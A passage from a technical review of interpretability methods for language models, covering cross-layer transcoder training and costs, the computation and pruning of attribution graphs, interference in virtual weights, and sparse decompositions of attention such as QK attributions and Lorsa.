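They recommend PyTorch's CSR format for most purposes, because it is almost as fast as Meta's kernel and allows the number of active features to vary between tokens. CLT-Forge uses `embedding_bag`, which took more than twice as long to decode in this test.

Sparse decoding saves much less time than one would expect from the number of weights it skips. When a GPU multiplies full matrices, it loads each row of the decoder once and uses it for many tokens. A sparse kernel loads the rows again for each token, so its speed depends on how fast the GPU can read from memory. Draye and colleagues found that with 65,536 features per layer, sparse decoding was faster only when fewer than about 100 features were active. With 16,384 features, the limit was about 20. CLT-Forge therefore starts with full matrices and switches to sparse decoding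 when L0 has fallen far enough. In the Llama run, L0 was below 100 after a third of the training.

Google DeepMind adapted OpenAI's idea for JAX, a programming framework that works best with fixed-size arrays. Each GPU or similar chip holds a share of the features from every layer and selects the same number of active ones, so array shapes stay fixed but some layers can have more active features than others. However, each chip now selects its strongest features without comparing them with those on other chips. When the researchers described the method, they did not know whether this would harm large CLTs.

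Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic estimated that sparse kernels could reduce a CLT's computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but they had not used them when they published their CLT method. Their JumpReLU training also sends gradients to features slightly too weak to be active, and a sparse kernel would leave those features out. They thought this omission might not matter but had not tested it.

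### Updating the weights

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe for SAEs, on its Transformer Circuits Thread, uses batches of 32,768 tokens, lowers the learning rate to zero over the last fifth of training, and limits the size of the gradient. For CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues list only what they changed. They set the learning rate roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the computation required, much as Sparsify does with the number of features. They also used smaller starting decoder weights for models with more layers. The largest CLT for their 18-layer model trained on about 3 billion tokens, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 16 billion.

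Memory is a harder problem than the learning rate. Most trainers update the weights with the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for each weight. Lindsey and colleagues found that the weights can be stored in 16 bits, but training is usually unstable unless the averages are stored in 32. At these precisions, the 20.4 billion weights of the Llama CLT take up about 41 GB and their averages 163 GB, while an H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory. Lindsey and colleagues had some success leaving out one of the averages and, in some cases, storing both in 8 bits.

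Training can use the language model's predictions as well as the reconstruction error. Sparsify offers this for SAEs as an experimental feature. Lindsey and colleagues tried it on skip transcoders for GPT-2 that had already been trained in the ordinary way. They replaced all the MLPs at once and penalised the difference between the new predictions and the original model's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the unexplained variance hardly changed. But the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, so they did not pursue the idea. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

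### What a training run costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of CLTs for two open models:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Computation | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ operations | about 3,844 |

A simple calculation gives a result close to the first estimate. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers. Each feature has one encoder vector and on average 13.5 decoder vectors, so 2 million features have about 67 billion weights. For each token, each weight needs one multiplication and one addition for the prediction and about four more operations for the gradients, so a billion tokens take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. The hours are calculated for a GPU running at half its maximum speed, and neither estimate accounts for sparse kernels.

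Actual runs can take much longer than such estimates. Draye and colleagues trained their Llama CLT, which has about a million features, on 300 million tokens in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The same arithmetic gives only about 20 GPU-hours. Data loading, network traffic and GPUs running below half speed probably account for much of the difference.

The estimated compute for the Gemma 9B run is 18 times that for the 2B run, although the model has only about four times as many weights, because the 9B estimate assumes more features, more tokens, longer vectors and more layers for each feature to write to.

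### Reusing trained weights

Many researchers avoid these storage and compute requirements by using weights that someone else has trained. In 2024, before Anthropic published its attribution graphs, Google DeepMind released transcoders for Gemma 2 2B as part of Gemma Scope, a collection made up mostly of SAEs. In 2025, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released circuit-tracer, a library that computes such graphs. Its first version used the Gemma Scope transcoders, so they did not have to train new ones for Gemma 2 2B.

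Software that reuses the weights must apply the right activation function and read from the right point in the model. For example, circuit-tracer's transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models read the MLP input after normalisation, so a program that passed them the unnormalised vector would get the wrong features.

The Qwen3 transcoders cover models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 163,840 features per layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used them to study whether models plan words in advance. In one test, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" that led it to write "an" instead of "a" before the word. The project would have been much larger if Hanna and Ameisen had needed to train their own transcoders for all five models.

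In August 2025, Lin (2025) announced the release of CLT weights for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, together with clt-training and a version of circuit-tracer that could load CLTs. This earlier release casts doubt on Draye and colleagues' 2026 description of CLT-Forge as the first open-source implementation to train CLTs for a billion-parameter model.

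According to Hansen, circuit-tracer can also load the CLTs that the company BluelightAI trained for Qwen3 models. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that circuit-tracer now supported TopK transcoders, including a set from researchers at Meta. The update also added support for OpenMOSS's transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, which come with a separate sparse model for attention.

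Draye and colleagues plan to release CLTs for models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Zhuo and colleagues have released one for Qwen3-8B. The CLT-Forge developers are also working on ways to fine-tune published CLTs and transcoders on a single GPU, so that groups with small budgets can adapt them.

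## How an attribution graph is computed

To compute an attribution graph, a researcher picks a prompt and an output to explain, such as the token "DAG" after the name of the fictional analytics group. A program works out how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, then discards whatever had little influence. Most of the ideas behind this method date from 2024, when several groups built circuits (graphs of interacting parts) from SAE and transcoder features.

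### Circuits before 2025

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. The reconstructions missed 1–15% of the variance. Instead of ignoring the missing part, they made it a node in the graph:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

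Including the error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ makes the right-hand side equal the real activation vector, so the model's behavior is unchanged. Attribution graphs have error nodes for the same reason.

To measure how much a node matters, Marks and colleagues compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They looked at how much the model's preference between "is" and "are" would shift if the node took its value from the other prompt. Running the model once per node would take too long, so they estimated the shift by multiplying the change in the node's value by a gradient. They kept the nodes and edges whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold.

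On subject–verb agreement, a circuit of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The comparison somewhat favors the smaller circuit because each of its error nodes is a whole vector, while a neuron is a single number. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the error nodes of the residual stream.

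These effects are estimates because the gradients pass through the model's MLPs. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, and Dunefsky and colleagues avoided the approximation by replacing the MLPs with transcoders. Both groups also held attention patterns fixed, an approach that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had explored in 2021 for models without MLPs. Once the pattern is fixed, an attention head only multiplies each token's vector by a constant matrix and adds up the results.

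One of Ge and colleagues' circuits in GPT-2 small explains a feature that is active inside square brackets. The main input to this feature is a feature for opening brackets. After a nested pair of brackets has closed, the opening-bracket feature contributes 314% of the activation, and negative contributions, mainly from a feature for closing brackets, bring the total back down.

| Work | Features | Edges | Reconstruction errors | Pruning |
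|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | SAEs | Estimated with gradients | Nodes in the graph | Threshold on each estimated effect |
| Ge and colleagues | SAEs, with transcoders for MLPs | Exact for fixed attention | Removed as uninterpretable | Threshold applied during the backward pass |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | Per-layer transcoders | Exact for fixed attention | Left out | Strongest contributors at each step |
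| Ameisen and colleagues | Cross-layer transcoder | Exact for fixed attention and normalisation | Nodes in the graph | Influence on the output through the whole graph |

### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues combined error nodes with transcoder edges by building a special model for each prompt, the local replacement model. The program first runs the prompt through the original model and records its activations and attention patterns. It then makes three changes:

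1. Each MLP's output becomes the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error vector, which is the difference between the real output and the reconstruction on this prompt.
2. Each attention head uses its recorded attention pattern instead of calculating a new one.
3. Each normalisation step divides by the number it divided by in the recorded run.

The third change is necessary because normalisation rescales a vector by a number that depends on the vector itself, so it is not linear. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to a diffusion model that processes images and text, makes the same three substitutions. These substitutions do not change the model's output on the chosen input.

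The ordinary replacement model has no error vectors and recalculates its attention patterns, so its mistakes can build up from layer to layer. The local version reproduces every activation and output exactly, but only on the prompt it was built for. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from that point.

An exact match is therefore not evidence that the transcoder is good. If all its features were inactive, the error vectors would supply the whole MLP output and the match would still be exact, but the graph would consist mostly of error nodes.

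### Nodes and edges

The graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the error vectors and the most likely output tokens. A feature that is active on three tokens has three nodes. An edge runs from a source $s$ to a later target $t$, and its weight is the amount that $s$ adds directly to the input of $t$. For a source feature with activation $f_s$, the weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = f_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \big(\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,\mathbf{e}_t$$

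Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source and target, $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is the decoder vector that the source writes to layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the target's encoder vector. For a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term. The frozen Jacobian $J$ maps a vector written at the source's token and layer to the target's token and layer, adding up every route through attention heads and the residual stream.

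Suppose a feature on an early token has an activation of 2 and the decoder vector (0.8, 0.6). One attention head carries information from this token to a later one with an attention weight of 0.5, and the head's matrix swaps the two entries. The head adds 2 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8) at the later token, so a target feature there with the encoder vector (0, 1) receives 0.8. On a prompt where the attention weight is 0.1, the same feature with the same activation would contribute 0.16.

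The edges into a feature add up to the input to its activation function, apart from constant offsets. Hanna and Ameisen stress that these direct effects are exact, given the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. The graph doesn't show why a head attended to one token and not another.

The program computes all the edges into a target in a single backward pass, so the total computation grows with the number of active features. The pass starts from the target's encoder vector and treats MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants. To save time on long prompts, the program can start from the output and trace back only from the most influential nodes found so far.

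Graphs from CLTs have shorter paths than those from per-layer transcoders. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the CLT collapsed into features in layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, an interaction missing from the CLT graph. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph is less faithful.

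### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove most of them using a measure of how much each node affects the output through all paths. The program replaces each edge weight with its absolute value and divides by the total going into the target, so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these normalised weights, the influence along paths of every length is

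$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The entries of $A^2$ cover two-step paths, those of $A^3$ cover three-step paths, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its weights. If a graph has several possible output tokens, the program weights them by their probabilities.

A small example graph has two features, F1 and F2. The output gets 6 from F2, 2 from F1 and 2 from an error node. F2 gets 3 from F1 and 1 from another error node, and F1 gets all its input from the input token. Dividing each input by the node's total input gives normalised values for the output of 0.6 from F2, 0.2 from F1 and 0.2 from the error node, and for F2 of 0.75 from F1 and 0.25 from its error node.

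| Node | Paths to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.6 directly | 0.6 |
| F1 | 0.2 directly, and 0.75 × 0.6 through F2 | 0.65 |
| Input token | 1 × 0.65 through F1 | 0.65 |
| Error node into the output | 0.2 directly | 0.2 |
| Error node into F2 | 0.25 × 0.6 through F2 | 0.15 |

F1 contributes no more to the output directly than the error node does, but it has more influence than F2 because it also acts through F2. The error nodes have a combined influence of 0.35. Every path starts at either an input token or an error node, so the influences of the token and the errors add up to 1. The token's influence, 0.65, is the graph's replacement score.

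With the default settings, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. An edge's score is its normalised weight multiplied by its target's influence. In the example, the edge from F1 to F2 scores 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the edge from F1 to the output scores 0.2. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

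Ameisen and colleagues chose the pruning thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes does not come from errors, and it counts pruned nodes as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

This pruning is more global than the step-by-step method of Dunefsky and colleagues, which can miss a feature that acts through many weak routes because no single route looks important. Ge and colleagues' Hierarchical Attribution comes closer to Anthropic's method. It stops the backward pass at any node with a low score, so nothing gets credit for acting through a node that the final graph leaves out. On 20 test prompts, it consistently recovered more of the model's output than pruning after the pass.

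Because the program uses absolute values, influence measures the strength of a node's effect on the output but not its direction. A feature that suppresses the output can rank as high as one that promotes it, and two large contributions that nearly cancel will both look important. The original edges keep their signs.

Ameisen and colleagues tested influence by removing features on 20 prompts and recording how the output changed. A feature's influence predicted these changes better than its activation or its direct edge to the output. Between pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of removing the earlier feature was 0.72. These results are good evidence for using influence to decide what to keep, but the experiments held attention patterns fixed, so they did not test effects that occur through changes in attention.

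### Error nodes and inactive features

An error node has edges to later nodes but none coming in, since a transcoder cannot explain the part of an MLP's output that it failed to reconstruct. Any path traced back to an error node ends there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had activated the refusal features. In the joint report of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues also found that error nodes often blocked the paths they wanted to trace.

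The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and topics suppress the "can't answer" features, so the latter are missing from the graph when the model answers a question about Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a familiar person such as Jordan and one about an invented person such as Michael Batkin, and looking at every feature that was active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works if a researcher already suspects suppression, but searching tens of millions of inactive features without such a hint remains an open problem.

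### Weights that hold for every prompt

Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" because a graph may show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds any two numbers. Part of each edge, however, is the same for every prompt. When a source influences a target on the same token through the residual stream alone, the edge is the source's activation multiplied by the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. This dot product, called a virtual weight, is fixed. In principle, the virtual weights between all features would give a wiring diagram of the replacement model without running any prompts.

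The diagram contains many connections that the model never uses. Millions of features share a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so their vectors overlap and almost every pair has some virtual weight. Even a large weight has no effect if its two features are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. In their 18-layer model, many of the strongest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game led to features with no clear connection to games. A significant proportion of the largest positive weights in a sample joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

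One remedy is to combine the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ with how active the source $i$ usually is when the target $j$ is active. The target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\mathbb{E}[f_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

The fraction is the source feature's average activation, weighted by the target's activation. Multiplying by it turns a virtual weight of 0.8 between features that are never active together into 0, and a weight of 0.1 into 0.5 if the source's weighted average is 5. With this measure, the feature for game names kept its strong connections to a similar feature and to one for ultimate frisbee, while many connections to unrelated features dropped out.

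The measure gives some tiny virtual weights high scores merely because their features are often active together. It also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their connection scores 0 even though it matters a great deal. Anthropic researchers were still using the measure in May 2026, in a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, to find which later features a given feature affects.

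Another remedy is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the connections among them made sense. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was connected to features for sums ending in 5.

### Interference in a one-layer model

According to a July 2025 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, analysing a whole model at once may depend on whether researchers can ignore interference weights. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers tested this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), using a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out all of the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions,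 features and outputs.

Each weight received two scores. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss, or prediction error, would rise without it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". However, the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it. Ranking the weights by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top places and moved "E" up to second.

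Large virtual weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature active on Chinese text, the largest ones promoted pieces of Chinese characters. But for a feature active on line breaks in computer code, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text. Position also affected this feature through attention, and the two effects almost cancelled. A researcher who relied on the largest weights would have wrongly concluded that the feature depends on position.

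Removing the least effective 70% of the 331 million weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But that still leaves about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average, so a better test for interference would probably not remove many more.

Removing interference is therefore not enough to make even this tiny model readable. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a short description, and that other units might need far fewer connections. Some of their transcoder's features also had several unrelated meanings. Measuring helpfulness in larger models would take too much computation, so researchers still need measures that take less, such as TWERA. For now, a graph for one prompt is more practical because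 it contains only features that were active on that prompt.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

Several groups have reimplemented the method. The interpretability company Goodfire tested it on a task whose mechanism researchers had partly worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this to particular MLP neurons, which make later years more probable and earlier ones less probable.

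For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. The CLT had 79 active features per token and a token accuracy of 59%, similar to Anthropic's results. Goodfire wrote its own code to compute and prune the graph. From the graph for the 1711 prompt, the researchers took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. They then varied the starting year and calculated which end years each feature promoted.

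Many of the features clearly had to do with comparing numbers, but they worked differently from the neurons found in 2023:

- One of the most influential features promoted end years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90.
- Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted end years from about 10 to 30.
- A third did the reverse of the task and promoted small numbers.
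- A fourth promoted even end years after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it was active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".

The replication shows that the method can find relevant features without the experiments that Hanna and colleagues needed in 2023. It did not recover the same mechanism, perhaps because of the method. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from sparse training, which rewards features that are rarely active.

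Goodfire also calculated each feature's effect on the output separately, although the features act together. For several features, the calculated effects did not match the texts that activated them most strongly. For example, the feature that promoted numbers above 60 was most active before the largest year in a list, which suggests a real comparison. The researchers could not explain the mismatch. They noted that their method was designed for the original model's neurons, which write to one layer, and may not suit features that write to many.

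## Attention layers, which transcoders leave out

A transcoder reads and writes at a single token, so information in an attribution graph moves between tokens only through the model's own attention heads. Because the graph computation freezes their attention patterns, the graph cannot show why a head attended to one token and not another, even though on some prompts that selection is most of what the model does.

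### What a head moves and where it looks

An attention head uses separate weights to choose tokens and to copy information from them. For a token $q$ (the query) and each token $k$ up to that point (the keys), it first computes a score:

$$S_{qk}=\mathbf{x}_q^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$ are the residual stream vectors at the two tokens. The softmax function turns the scores of all the keys into attention weights $A_{qk}$, which are positive and add up to 1. The head then adds the following to the residual stream at token $q$:

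$$\sum_k A_{qk}\,W_{OV}\,\mathbf{x}_k$$

An attention head's QK (query–key) circuit determines which positions it attends to, and its OV (output–value) circuit determines what information it moves from them.

Suppose only two tokens compete for attention, with scores of 2 and 1. The softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and freezing the attention pattern turns these weights into constants. The graph then includes the OV circuit but not the scores. If a feature raised the first token's score from 1 to 2, thereby raising the token's weight from 0.5 to 0.73, the graph does not show this effect.

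### Two prompts the graphs could not explain

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless", and described two of them. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. It shows only that the model wrote the name because it was in the prompt.

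Researchers had known since 2021 how small models made only of attention layers complete a repeated phrase such as "Aunt Sally". One head copies information about each token to the next one, so the token "Sally" also carries the information that "Aunt" came before it. A later head, called an induction head, attends from the second "Aunt" to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt" and copies it. Ameisen and colleagues conceded that, on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, their method was in a sense a step backward.

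The second prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B and to a feature on the tokens after it, but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers searched manually and found three features that are active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features matter. They guessed that an attention head at the end of the prompt attends to these features and retrieves the letter stored with them, but they could not test this with the graph.

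Several kinds of sparse model can add attention to the picture:

| Method | What it reads | What it learns to match | Does it explain where heads look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | An attention layer's output at one token | The same output | No |
| Multitoken transcoder | The residual stream at all tokens | The attention layer's output | No, it borrows the original patterns |
| Residual-stream SAE with QK attributions | The residual stream at one token | The same activations | Yes, through pairs of features |
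| Lorsa | The residual stream at all tokens | The attention layer's output | Yes, but for its own patterns |
| QK transcoder | A head's inputs at the query and key tokens | The head's attention pattern | Yes |

### From attention-output SAEs to multitoken transcoders

The SAE recipe works unchanged on attention layers. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers in models with up to 2 billion parameters and found sparse, interpretable features. A layer's output is a sum over heads and source tokens, so researchers can split each feature's activation into contributions from each head and source token.

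In the informal Anthropic report *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added such features to attribution graphs alongside a CLT. The graphs then showed at which layer and token attention had acted, whereas an edge in a CLT-only graph sums the effects along every route through every head. The gain was smaller than they had expected, because many of the new features resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from it.

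They also tried features that cover the attention outputs of several layers. Some of these had to read the attention output as well as the residual stream before it, because the residual stream at one token does not contain the information that attention is about to bring from other tokens. For the same reason, an ordinary transcoder cannot imitate an attention layer.

Their multitoken transcoder gets around this by reading the whole text. It has an SAE-style encoder at the source token and a decoder at the destination, and each feature's activation passes between them through a fixed, learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Many of the 100,000 features trained on Anthropic's 18-layer model had clear patterns. One attended to the few 2s in a long list of 1s. When the researchers tied each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many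 active features to reach the same reconstruction error.

That result supports the idea of attention superposition, in which a model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads, much as it spreads a concept over several neurons. A behaviour may also span layers. An SAE trained jointly on the value vectors (what the heads read from each token, before weighting) of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. A researcher who examines one head at a time may therefore see only part of a behaviour.

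### QK attributions

The scores themselves can be explained with SAE features and no new training. If an SAE rewrites both residual stream vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$S_{qk}=\sum_{i,j} f_i(\mathbf{x}_q)\,f_j(\mathbf{x}_k)\;\mathbf{d}_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j+\text{bias and error terms}$$

If a query feature has an activation of 3, a key feature has an activation of 2, and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. In many models, the score also depends on the distance between tokens, which this formula leaves out.

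In 2024, Ge and colleagues used SAE features to show how one important attention pattern formed. Other papers applied the same idea to whole dictionaries. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams* passes the decoder vectors of a published layer-12 SAE through the heads of layer 13. The SAE has about 16,000 features, so each head has over 250 million possible feature pairs. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights to find "query specialists", features whose attention goes mostly to a few key features.

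For a single prompt the number of feature pairs is manageable, but 100 active features at each token still give 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens. To identify which heads to examine, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used head loadings in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. These measure how much each head contributed to an edge of the attribution graph.

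Head loadings, which measure each attention head's contribution to an edge, are hard to compute in transcoder graphs because an edge can run through chains of heads in several layers. With 16 heads per layer, a path through five layers can use any one head or none in each layer, which gives 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, possible paths. Kamath and colleagues avoid these chains by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. The attention part of each edge then has one term per head.

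They therefore gave up the transcoders that attribution graphs had been built on, which brings back the nonlinear edges through MLPs that transcoders were meant to remove. They had also tried multitoken transcoders and attention-output SAEs in place of residual-stream SAEs, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. SAE training carried over unchanged, but the graph computation needed adapting. It uses the SAE's encoder only to find which features are active.

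On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the key side of 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. The researchers suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the ones that stop attending to "Sally".

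In the multiple-choice question, the important heads usually attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Adding those features to a wrong option while suppressing them on the correct one changed the model's answer. This supports the guess from March 2025. How the model computes the "correct answer" features is still partly unknown, because error nodes hide their inputs from other tokens.

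Head loadings can matter even when the features on both sides of an edge look alike. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that detect a plausible or false statement get strong input from generic noun features and banana features, but the heads involved differ. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when they match, and another set when they clash. On the yellow prompt, replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer to "No".

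These examples come from a handful of prompts on one model, though the interventions make the explanations more convincing than the graphs alone would. A token's score alone also doesn't determine how much a head attends to it, because the attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores too. If a token's score stays at 2 while the only other token's score rises from 1 to 3, the first token's attention weight drops from 0.73 to 0.27. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores for every token but have no automatic way to pick out the competing tokens that matter.

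Shrinkage from an L1 penalty would do more damage here than in ordinary reconstruction, because a pair's contribution is the product of two activations. If both are 20% too low, the contribution is 36% too low. In *Unlocking the Address Book*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose TopK for their SAEs on stored keys and values because TopK avoids shrinkage.

### Low-rank sparse attention

Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to replace a whole attention layer with a wider one whose heads would be simple enough to interpret. They found a few such heads but could not get the training to work well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design, Lorsa, that researchers at OpenMOSS got to work.

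A Lorsa layer reads the residual stream at all tokens and learns to predict the attention layer's output by minimising the squared error. Each of its heads computes one number per token:

$$z_q=\sum_k A_{qk}\,\big(\mathbf{w}_v\cdot\mathbf{x}_k\big)$$

Each head then writes its activation $z_q$ times a fixed output vector. As in a TopK SAE, only the heads with the largest $z_q$ are active at each token. The output vectors serve the same role as an SAE's decoder, but the encoder had to be redesigned because a head's activation depends on earlier tokens and on an attention pattern.

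| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate attention patterns in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Weights per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Weights per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share one QK circuit to reduce the number of weights. Lorsa therefore breaks down the information that attention moves much more finely than it breaks down the attention patterns.

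About a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to behaviour spread over several original heads. For example, one induction head for the word "you" was split almost equally between two original heads in the same layer. On the prompt "36+62=", Llama's Lorsa used three heads to fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

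He and colleagues also compared Lorsa heads with features of attention-output SAEs of the same size on Pythia-160M, using automated scores for how well a language model could explain them. Across 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, and 15 showed no significant difference. By this test, Lorsa is about as interpretable as an SAE, and it also gives each unit an attention pattern. However, Lorsa's QK circuits differ from those of the original heads, so an explanation of a Lorsa pattern may not hold for the original heads.

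OpenMOSS's transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B come with a separate attention model, a Lorsa. In the graphs that Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026, Lorsa heads are nodes alongside transcoder features. For each head, the graphs show the single features and the query–key pairs that contributed most to its attention. They combine replacements for both MLP and attention layers with the pairwise method of QK attributions.

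SAE training methods have carried over too. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) initializes Lorsa's weights from the directions the original heads use. It derives the initial output weights from the value weights, much as SAE encoders start as copies of their decoders. The paper suggests trying the same for transcoders.

### Dictionaries trained on the attention pattern

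QK attributions depend on features from an SAE trained to reconstruct everything in the residual stream, including information that has no effect on where a head attends. A QK transcoder learns separate query and key features to reproduce the attention pattern, so it doesn't need to represent that information.

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, an early version of this approach, came out of a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24. It trained query and key transcoders together with a sparse mask that switches off most feature pairs. The transcoders needed smaller dictionaries and fewer active features than residual-stream SAEs, which fits the idea that much of the residual stream is irrelevant to attention.

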